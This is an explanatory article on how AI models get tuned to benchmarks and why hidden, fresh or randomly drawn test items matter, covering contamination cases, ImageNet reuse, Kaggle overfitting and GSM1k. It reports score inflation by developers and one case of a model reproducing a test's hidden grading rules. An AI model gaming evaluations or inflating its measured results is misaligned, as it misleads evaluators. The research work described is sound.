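# Tuning AI models to benchmarks, and why hidden or randomly drawn tests matter for measuring progress

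## How a model can be tuned to a test, and what hiding or drawing the questions at random achieves

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. To score a language model, an evaluator sends it the items one by one and runs a program that marks the answers. For a multiple-choice item, the program compares the model's letter with an answer key. For a programming item, it runs the model's code and checks the output. The score is usually the percentage of items the model got right, and most claims about how fast AI is improving are based on these percentages or on indices that combine them.

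HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems, and a model's score on them is useful only as a measure of how well it programs in general. Benchmark-specific optimisation, informally called benchmaxxing, is any choice in training, selection or testing that raises the score on one benchmark more than it raises the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, uses "benchmaxxing" more narrowly, for gains that come from quirks of the benchmark rather than from better transcription. The definition above also covers training that does improve the ability, but by less than the score suggests.

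To guard against tuning to the test, machine-learning researchers used to split their data into a training set and a test set, let builders do anything they liked with the training set, and rank the models on the test set, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Large language models have no such clearly separate training set. Their developers train them on much of the public internet, which includes public tests, whose items anyone can download. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, answers or close paraphrases in the training data, whether or not anybody intended it.

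### Seven ways to raise a score

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict the next piece of text over an enormous collection of documents, and the result is a base model. In post-training the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, partly with chosen examples and partly by trial and error. Tuning to a test can happen in either stage, or after both. Roughly from crude to subtle:

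1. Training on the items. The benchmark's own questions and answers go into the training data, or the developer fails to filter them out.
2. Training on paraphrases. A reworded question gets past a filter that looks for identical strings. For *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a team compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items and searched for identical passages, for near-duplicates and for tasks with the same meaning in other words.
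3. Training on synthetic look-alikes. The developer generates thousands of new questions with the benchmark's topics, length and answer format. No test item enters the data.
4. Reinforcement learning on the same task format. The model attempts tasks of the benchmark's type, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The model gets practice at the task and also at whatever the check happens to reward.
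5. Choosing among model versions by score. Part of the winner's lead is luck.
6. Choosing the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes the test.
7. Reporting only the favourable tests. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, list this among the standard weaknesses of AI evaluation. It changes no score, only which scores people see.

The crudest method can leave plain traces. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, switching off the signals that normally end an answer, and comparing the output with the rest of the test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and the misspelling "examble" that one of them contains. Over all its runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval,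 against 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, which moved it from first of the four to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's 1.5 and Tencent's 1.3.

Those losses only approximate inflation, which is the part of a score that would disappear on equally difficult items the developer could not have prepared for. ERNIE's recomputed HumanEval score is 3.66%, or six problems, but a model from 2026 can surely write more than six short Python functions it has never seen. The penalty therefore removes too much credit for the items it flags. It also misses some items, because the matching rule requires the whole question and answer to match word for word, and training on paraphrases would go undetected.

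Whether tuning to a test also makes a model more capable depends on the method. Memorising the solutions to 164 problems teaches a model very little programming. Picking the highest-scoring of a dozen versions yields a slightly better model on average, but its score exaggerates the improvement. A good harness is a real improvement if customers get the same one. Training on look-alike questions or with reinforcement learning may also build real skill, since a model that has practised on 50,000 invented algebra problems probably can do more algebra. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) state in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that using knowledge of the test's tasks during training is not malpractice. They object to its effect on comparisons. If one developer has trained its model on exam questions and another has not, the difference between the two scores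 reflects that practice as well as any other differences between the models.

The evidence so far suggests that gains from tuning coding agents (models that work through a programming job on their own, with tools) to one benchmark carry over poorly to other tasks. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites Shibaev and colleagues for the finding that optimising on one coding benchmark transferred only to a limited extent to others. MaxxBench, a test by Lo and Lo, takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code, with new reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which two Chinese models scored lower on the altered tasks than on the originals. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops look like the result of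 tuning, but the altered tasks may also be harder, and we can't separate the two explanations from these scores alone.

### What each safeguard stops

Evaluators' main defences against tuning are to hide the test items, write new ones, vary them using templates, and draw them at random from a large pool.

In a hidden test, the evaluator withholds the items or the answers. As long as these stay secret, nobody can train on the items or on paraphrases of them. But developers usually know the format, so they can still produce similar items, and if they can submit many times, they can still keep the version that scored best. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, therefore shows a public ranking during each contest but decides the final result on a separate test set that it uses only once. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) used this arrangement to study the effects of reusing a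 test.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret from AI developers than from people who take human exams. A student who takes the SAT, the American college entrance test, may remember a few questions afterward. A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send every question there in full, and the developer could log them, as Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* An unpublished test whose questions are sent to commercial models this way is called semi-private.

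Hidden grading rules can also leak. Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line and grades them with tests that the model does not see while it works. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was prompted to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. The model could have guessed them, since textbook ranges are fairly standard, but the difference between it and its predecessor is harder to explain by guessing. Under the same prompting, an automatic judge found hidden rules in the lists for 34 of 66 tasks with Kimi K3.1 Pro and for 6 of 66 with Kimi K3.

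Hiding a test makes it harder to trust, because outsiders cannot check what it measures or whether the evaluator favours a paying client. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions secret but making the test's design public. They point to NIST, the American standards institute, which keeps its face-recognition test data from vendors but publishes its protocols and results. Wohnig and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a hash of the test beforehand (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does) and later reveal a randomly chosen part of the items, so that others can check that part against the code.

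Test items written or collected after a model's training ended don't need to be secret on the day of the test. Truong and colleagues cite an example from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. New tasks can also be written from scratch instead of adapted from existing code. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks that their makers never contributed back to the software projects concerned, which limits contamination. New items lose their protection once they are published, and MaxxBench's 89 alterations were a way to restore it.

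The larger problem with new items is that a model may score lower on them simply because they are harder. To rule this out, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (*Benchmark Inflation*, 2024) wrote a substitute for one category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and accepted it only after four tests found no clear difference between the two sets. Three models that predated TruthfulQA scored about the same on both. A classifier trained to sort the items was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. People asked to pick the newly written item out of three were right 31.3% of the time, slightly below chance. A computer comparison of the items' meanings also found no clear difference. Some of the twenty later models scored up to 16 points lower on the substitute than on the original.

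Even so, the check on difficulty was weak. It relied on old models, which perform poorly, and for two of the three the margin of error on the difference was more than 7 points, so it could have missed a moderate gap in difficulty. Such a gap is unlikely to explain a 16-point difference in scores, but it could more easily explain one of 8 points. The team also had to leave out the adversarial part of TruthfulQA because the benchmark's makers had selected those questions with a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection.

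A test can use randomised templates instead of fixed questions. A program takes a template such as "a shop sells *a* apples at *b* pence each", fills in new numbers and names for every test, and computes the right answer, so memorising earlier answers doesn't help. But a developer who knows or guesses the template can generate a hundred thousand instances and train a model on them, and the model can become excellent at that one kind of sum.

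In a random draw, the evaluator picks the scored items at random from a large pool after developers have submitted their models. Suppose the pool holds 100,000 items and a developer has drilled its model on 1,000 of them. On average, 1% of the drawn items will be ones the model was drilled on, so the drilling can raise the expected score by at most one percentage point. If the pool is just the 164 problems of HumanEval, a developer can drill its model on all of them, and drawing at random doesn't limit the gain.

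Truong and colleagues review a related economic argument about incentives. Ederer and colleagues (2018) modelled an employer who announces that chance will decide which of two sets of weights determines a worker's pay. The worker then has to spread effort over several tasks. This scheme can work better than the best fully open one when the worker is averse to risk and knows his own strengths better than the employer does. A developer facing a random draw of test items has a similar incentive to prepare for the whole pool, since preparing for particular items rarely helps.

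That preparation can still be tuning. If every item in the pool is a four-option question of about sixty words, a developer can raise a model's score across all 100,000 items by training it on questions of that format and length. The random draw gives an unbiased estimate for the pool, meaning that the average score over all possible draws equals the model's score on the entire pool. Drawing at random does not make the pool any more like the work that people want done.

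### The error of a score

A random draw has one more advantage: its error is known. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of any benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent right-or-wrong items, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 300 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 75.5% to 84.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. As Miller makes clear, the items in most benchmarks were not drawn from a larger population, so the population the formula assumes is hypothetical. When an evaluator draws items at random from a pool, that population exists, and the standard error estimates how far the score is likely to be from the model's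 score on the whole pool.

The naive standard error treats questions as independent, so it can understate the uncertainty in a score when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error for DROP was about three times the naive one. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Averaging repeated attempts at each question reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from which questions were drawn.

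### Why chance should also decide which items to publish

An evaluator who publishes half of a benchmark and hides the other half can compare a model's scores on the two halves. The difference reflects the effect of exposure to the published questions, any difference in difficulty between the halves, and chance. Suppose the evaluator published the 300 items that were ready first and hid 300 that came in later from more experienced writers. The hidden half would probably be harder, so every model would score lower on it, including models that nobody tuned, and the gap would be a poor measure of tuning.

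If the evaluator instead shuffles all 600 items and splits them in half before publishing any, the halves can differ in difficulty only by chance, which the standard error already accounts for. Randomised medical trials use chance rather than the doctor's judgement to decide who gets the drug for the same reason. This is also why Haimes and colleagues reserve the word "holdout" for a randomly selected subset of the same data, and why they had to run four tests before accepting a later imitation as a substitute. If items come in groups, such as questions about the same passage, the evaluator should assign whole groups at random so that related questions don't end up in both halves.

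Take a model that scores 80% on 300 public items and 70% on 300 hidden ones. The standard errors are 2.3 and 2.6 points. For two independent samples Miller combines them as

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{2.3^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 3.5$$

The difference is 10 points, give or take 6.9, so the true effect is plausibly between about 3 and 17 points. If exposure had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about 1 in 200 random splits. The evaluator can therefore be fairly sure that publication raised the score, but has only a rough idea by how much.

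Comparisons between two models can be less noisy, because both models answer the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends computing the difference item by item, which removes the noise that comes from both models finding the same questions hard. Comparing models can also partly correct for a split between public and hidden items that was not randomised. If a model that cannot have seen the public half scores 6 points lower on the hidden half, and a suspect model scores 16 points lower, then difficulty accounts for about 6 of the 16 points. The correction is rough, since different items may be hard for a weak model and a strong one.

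Even when a test is split perfectly into public and hidden halves, the gap between the two scores measures only what the developer gained from seeing particular questions. Training on similar questions raises the scores on both halves and leaves no gap, as does a leak of the hidden half. The gap is therefore best read as a minimum for how much the public score is inflated, and finding no gap doesn't rule out inflation.

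### Level and rate

An inflated score is not the same thing as an inflated speed of improvement. Write the measured score as true ability plus inflation. Over any period, then,

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \text{change in inflation}$$

Suppose true ability, measured on the test's scale, rises from 40 to 50 in a year while score inflation rises from 5 to 15. The public score then rises from 45 to 65, a gain of 20 points when the real gain is 10. If inflation had stayed at 5, the score would have risen from 45 to 55, so every score would have been too high but the rate of progress would have been right. Inflation can also shrink, and it must near the top of the scale, because a model whose true score is 95% can gain at most 5 points from it. A public benchmark may therefore understate progress close to saturation, where the best models score so near the maximum that the test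 no longer separates them.

When test preparation inflates newer models' scores more than older ones', the difference can look like a real advance. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, newer models appear to score higher than older ones for the same amount of computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task and found that old and new models then followed the same curve. The newer models' apparent advantage on that benchmark came from better preparation for the test.

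*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale of capability, offers contrary evidence. It classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a result on it, and compared nine such benchmarks with ten others, all from 2024 or later. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first set, about a sixth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, so the result was not statistically significant. Publishing a result is a loose sign of tuning, and nineteen benchmarks are not many, but inflation that was both large and general should still have shown up more clearly. The difference would also distort measured progress only if it changed over time. If all of it had arisen within one year, it would have added about a sixth to that year's apparent progress.

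Measuring a change in inflation takes far more items than detecting inflation. In the example with 5 points one year and 15 the next, if the evaluator uses 300 fresh public items and 300 fresh hidden ones each year, the gap between public and hidden scores has a standard error of about 4 points each year, and the change in the gap has a standard error of 5.7 points. A rise of 10 points, enough to double the apparent speed of progress, would not reach the usual threshold for significance. With 1,200 items of each kind, it would easily do so. Reusing the same items in both years would also reduce the error, but the hidden ones would have had a year to leak.

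## ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle: does a test set wear out when it is reused?

Before language models, people who distrusted public benchmarks worried more about overuse than contamination. In the 2010s, image-recognition researchers competed on two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand classes. Year after year, everyone trained on the same training images and reported accuracy on the same test images. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, and many of them involved far more than one evaluation. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept the test set locked away instead of reusing it.

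Researchers worry that reusing a test set can lead to adaptive overfitting. A researcher changes a model, tests it, and keeps the change only if the score rises. She never trains on the test images, but she learns a little about them from every score. Some of the changes she keeps are real improvements, and others happen to suit those images. After enough rounds the accidental gains add up, and the model scores higher on the test than it would on new images from the same source.

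Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how someone could deliberately inflate a public score through repeated submissions. Their imaginary contest has 12,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, of which 4,000 count towards the public score. The attacker submits lists of random guesses, which each score about 50%. She keeps the lists that score slightly higher by luck and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The vote combines their small advantages on the 4,000 public labels, so after 400 submissions the combined list would score about 57% on those labels, by a rough calculation. It would still score about 50% on the other 8,000, because the public scores she used to choose the lists don't depend on those labels.

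### How many looks a test set can stand

Suppose first that researchers fix $k$ models before anyone has seen a score. Write $R_S(f)$ for the share of the $n$ test items that model $f$ gets wrong, and $R_D(f)$ for its error rate on the whole population that the items came from. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one model's test error is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The union bound then adds up those chances over all $k$ models:

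$$\Pr\{\text{some } |R_S(f_t) - R_D(f_t)| > \varepsilon\} \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For a test of 10,000 items and a 5% risk of being wrong, the formula puts a single model's score within 1.4 percentage points of its true value. For 1,000 models it puts every score within 2.3 points, and for a million models within 3.0. The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so testing many models hardly wears out a test set if they are fixed in advance.

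The argument fails once a submission depends on earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be independent of the test items. But if the researcher uses the first score to choose the second model, different test items could have led to a different choice. A valid union bound would have to cover every model the researcher might have submitted after any sequence of scores. A test of 10,000 items has 10,001 possible scores, which allows 10,001 different second submissions and about 100 million different third ones. After a thousand rounds the bound is useless. A better proof would not help, because the majority-vote attack produces an error that grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$.

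### Two remedies from 2015

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reduces what each score gives away:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and records each team's best published score.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it without showing the result.
3. If it beats the team's best by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
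4. If it doesn't, the team sees its old best score again.

A team can therefore learn nothing from small fluctuations. With one-point steps, its score can rise at most a hundred times, however often it submits, so it learns almost nothing from most submissions. That keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the union bound to work again. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the published best score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm.

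The Ladder's drawback is that a team never learns how a failed submission scored. To see whether this would spoil a real contest, Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The ranking barely changed, which shows that the Ladder was harmless but not that it was needed, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported that contestants can exploit a vulnerability in the Ladder to overfit severely when the test is small. Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) added randomness to the method, so that the guaranteed error shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$.

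The Ladder grew out of the reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* as a method for any kind of data analysis. A holdout is data that an analyst sets aside to check her conclusions. She can use the training data freely, but only an algorithm has access to the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) formally sets out one version, called Thresholdout. If she asks how accurate a model is, the algorithm computes the accuracy on both sets. If the figures roughly agree, it returns the training figure, and she learns only that the model isn't overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts from her budget. It stops answering once the budget is gone.

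The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any single record barely changes the probability of any output. Dwork and colleagues proved that conclusions reached through such an algorithm also hold, with high probability, for the population the data came from. Roughly, an analyst can't tune her model to individual records if she can't detect their influence. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) estimates that the number of permitted uses grows with the square of the number of records.

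### Two hundred submissions from Baidu

In practice, contest organisers relied mainly on limiting how often people could submit. ImageNet kept the labels of its official test set on a server and allowed two submissions a week. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu claimed a record on ImageNet, ahead of Google. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu's Artificial Intelligence Supercomputer Beats Google at Image Recognition* (2015) quoted Baidu scientist Ren Wu as saying the company was now "leading the race in computer intelligence".

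Within a week, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had got round the submission limit by opening several accounts. In a second notice on 2 June, it named Baidu and reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 within five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organisers said the team's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for twelve months.

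Wu's team apologised for what it called a mistake. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu then investigated, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him. Wu disputed this, telling AIwire (2015) that his team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". The team withdrew its paper, *Deep Image*, and the withdrawal notice cites a mistake in submitting to the ImageNet server.

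An early version of *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) gives an error rate of 5.33%, counting an answer as wrong if the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images, so the standard error of such a figure is about 0.07 points. If all 200 submissions had been equally good and unrelated, the lowest error rate among them would have been about 0.2 points too low by chance. Near-identical models make mostly the same errors, so the gain from picking the best score was probably smaller. The organisers called the possible advantage small but potentially significant, which seems right, since the leading teams were by then competing over fractions of a point. They also noted that the team could have used the scores to decide which methods to develop further, a benefit that is harder to calculate.

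### New photographs for old tests

No one knew whether a decade of ordinary use had spoiled these benchmarks until Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they took pictures with matching keywords from the same larger collection as the original and had two graduate students label them, as students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they rebuilt the validation set, which has public labels and which most researchers had used to develop and test their models. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000. The team then tested models from across the decade on the new sets.

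Every model did worse on the new pictures. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: cudaconvnet, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
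| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

A drop of 11 points looks like proof that researchers had exhausted the test, but the order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model slipped to third, by a tiny margin, and AlexNet was 64th on both tests. New accuracy also followed old accuracy along a straight line:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } acc_{new} = 1.69\,acc_{orig} - 72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet: } acc_{new} = 1.11\,acc_{orig} - 20.2\%$$

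Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. If tuning had produced the recent models' high scores, these slopes would have been below 1. Recent models came out of many more rounds of tuning on the same test images than early ones did, so their scores would have been the most inflated and would have fallen the most on new pictures. In the extreme case, accuracy on new pictures would have stopped rising and the slope would have been zero. Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new pictures because those pictures were a little harder.

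A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier close to 100% tends to lose less accuracy than a weaker one when a test gets harder. Recht and colleagues account for this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and accuracy depends on the distance between them along a normal curve. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, estimated from cudaconvnet's drop, the best CIFAR-10 classifier should score 95.5% on the new test, and it did. On ImageNet, the same calculation from AlexNet's drop predicts 73.7% for the best classifier, which scored 72.2%. So there is no sign of growing inflation on CIFAR-10, and there is room for perhaps a point or two on ImageNet, where reported accuracy rose by 26 points over the period. Even the 1.5-point gap on ImageNet could have another cause, such as a different mix of easy and hard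 images.

ImageNet scores are sensitive to the choice of pictures. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of ImageNet workers picked each photograph as an example of its class. The average was 73% in their main test set, close to the 71% they measured for the original images. When they instead chose the most readily recognised photographs, with an average of 93%, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. Scores on the two new sets differed by about 14 points, although both sets came from the same pool and had correct labels. A difference in difficulty could therefore plausibly explain the drop, but this measure doesn't show what that difference is, since the main set matched the original on it and models still scored 12 points lower on average.

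The old ImageNet test gave a roughly accurate measure of the field's progress. Between AlexNet and the best model, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old test and by 28.2 on the new one. But the 83% score on the old test was far too high an estimate of the accuracy to expect on similar photographs.

Recht and colleagues acknowledged that reusing the test might have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the ranking or the slope. To rule that out, they would have needed a randomly chosen part of the original images that had been kept hidden for years, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

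### 120 competitions with a random split

Kaggle had already been making such splits. It randomly assigns each contest's test items to the public or private ranking and releases them all without labels, so contestants shouldn't be able to tell which ranking an item counts towards. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

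The closest analysis covered the 34 Kaggle contests scored by plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores were nearly equal, and the organisers of the remaining contest confirmed that its public-private split wasn't properly random. The busiest contest drew 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 public test items. If contestants had fixed all those submissions in advance, the Hoeffding and union bounds would have put every score within about half a percentage point of the true accuracy. Contestants could react to every score, so that guarantee didn't apply, but the public and private results still agreed closely.

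There was some overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In most of the four largest contests, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, as adaptive overfitting would produce. But the effects were small. Among the top submissions in one of the four contests, on insurance purchases, the public score overstated the private one by about a point. In another, on speech recognition, it understated the private score by about as much.

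The larger gaps came from five contests with a faulty split or very little data. One had a public test of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 items, all from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and many language-model benchmarks are far smaller.

Individual contestants could still overfit to the public ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes Kaggle's contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and the resulting peak did not appear in the private scores. The top ten teams had similar scores, so even a small loss of score could move a team down many places.

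So much reuse may have done so little damage because, as Blum and Hardt suggest, researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the old record, and ignore small changes in score, they learn little about the particular test items. Recht and colleagues add that researchers choose from a narrow range of models. The models were all trained on the same images with similar methods, and on CIFAR-10 the neural networks made many of the same mistakes. A test can wear out only if people can find models that do unusually well on its particular items, and ordinary training may rarely produce one. The available data don't favour either explanation.

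### Do rankings survive?

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, concludes more broadly in the Max Planck Institute's summary of his book that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models does. Besides the rebuilt tests, he cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. However, measuring progress also requires knowing how much better this year's model is than last year's, which a ranking doesn't show.

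Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking but object to treating the scores as measurements. One of them, Olawale Salaudeen, had worked with Hardt on the stability of rankings. They cite Teney and colleagues (2023) and Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) for cases in which accuracy on an original test is unrelated or inversely related to accuracy on a changed one. For example, if most cows in the original photographs stood on grass, a classifier could score well by recognising grass, and the better it did this, the worse it would do with cows on a beach.

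Sühr and colleagues conclude from these cases that accuracy figures mean little even though rankings are stable. But an inverse relation would also reverse the rankings, so the cases are stronger evidence against Hardt's claim than Sühr and colleagues acknowledge. The most likely explanation is that rankings hold when the new test resembles the old one, as it did for Recht and colleagues, and can change when a shortcut that worked on the old test stops working.

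They add, citing Shi and colleagues (2023), that rankings are stable only if all the models trained on the same data. Competitors in the ImageNet contests mostly did use the same data and differed in how they built and trained their models, so a higher score meant a better method. Language models don't meet this condition, because each developer trains on its own collection of web text, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Hardt thinks the resulting differences in test preparation threaten the validity of rankings, and compares the situation to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by cramming.

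His proposed remedy is to train every model on the same examples of a task before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), a single underlying factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores across benchmarks and models after this training, and for 93% within one family of models. The paper speculates that, in scores obtained without this shared training, much of the variation the factor doesn't explain reflects how much each model had trained on each kind of task. The shared training can't remove test answers that a model has already memorised, and an evaluator can't apply it to a closed model unless the developer allows further training.

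Training on the test answers also leaks far more information than anything the ImageNet and Kaggle studies examined. A score on 10,000 images can take 10,001 values, so it conveys at most about 13 bits. The answer key, which assigns each image one of a thousand classes, contains up to about 100,000 bits. Researchers who looked at scores for ten years got only tiny, mostly useless pieces of the key, whereas a model trained on a web page containing the key can learn all of it at once.

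## Exam questions in mathematics and science: rewritten, randomised and newly set papers

Recht and colleagues' method of rebuilding a test from scratch also works for language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied it to GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all solvable with basic arithmetic. In one, the solver must work out how many pages James writes in a year if he "writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week". By mid-2024 the best models solved more than 95% of the test problems, whose answers anyone could download.

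### A replica written by hand

Zhang's team, at the data company Scale AI, wrote a replacement called GSM1k and kept it private. Only humans wrote the problems, so that no language model could pass on GSM8K problems it had memorised. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many. The team asked for short and long problems in the same proportions as in GSM8K. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. That removed about a third of the 2,108 problems. After a further quality check, the team discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. That left 1,205 problems.

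The team also checked whether GSM1k was harder:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

None of these checks is strong alone. With fourteen people, the margin of error on the difference is about three quarters of a problem, and the two old models could solve very few problems on either test. But GSM1k is unlikely to be much harder than GSM8k, because some models, including several of Anthropic's Claude models, scored slightly higher on it.

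The largest drop on the new problems was about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K in almost every size and version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Some little-known models near the top of a public ranking of open models also did much worse on GSM1k, which suggests that their makers had tuned them to GSM8K. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, lost little or nothing.

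For a model that scores about 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points between two tests of this size. A drop of 8 points is well beyond that, but a drop of 2 points in a single model means little. The evidence against Phi and Mistral is stronger than any one model's score could provide, because so many of their models show the drop. Zhang and colleagues compared models with similar GSM8K scores and found that some scored lower on GSM1k while others didn't. If GSM1k were simply harder, the scores of models of similar ability should have fallen by similar amounts.

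To look for memorisation, the GSM1k researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the test a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so this probability accounts for about a third of the variation in how models rank by the size of their drop. Some of the rest is noise, and some could come from training on similar problems, which can raise a GSM8K score without making the test's exact wording much more probable. The correlation could also overstate memorisation, since a model trained on a lot of school mathematics would assign a high probability to such text even if the test wasn't in its training data.

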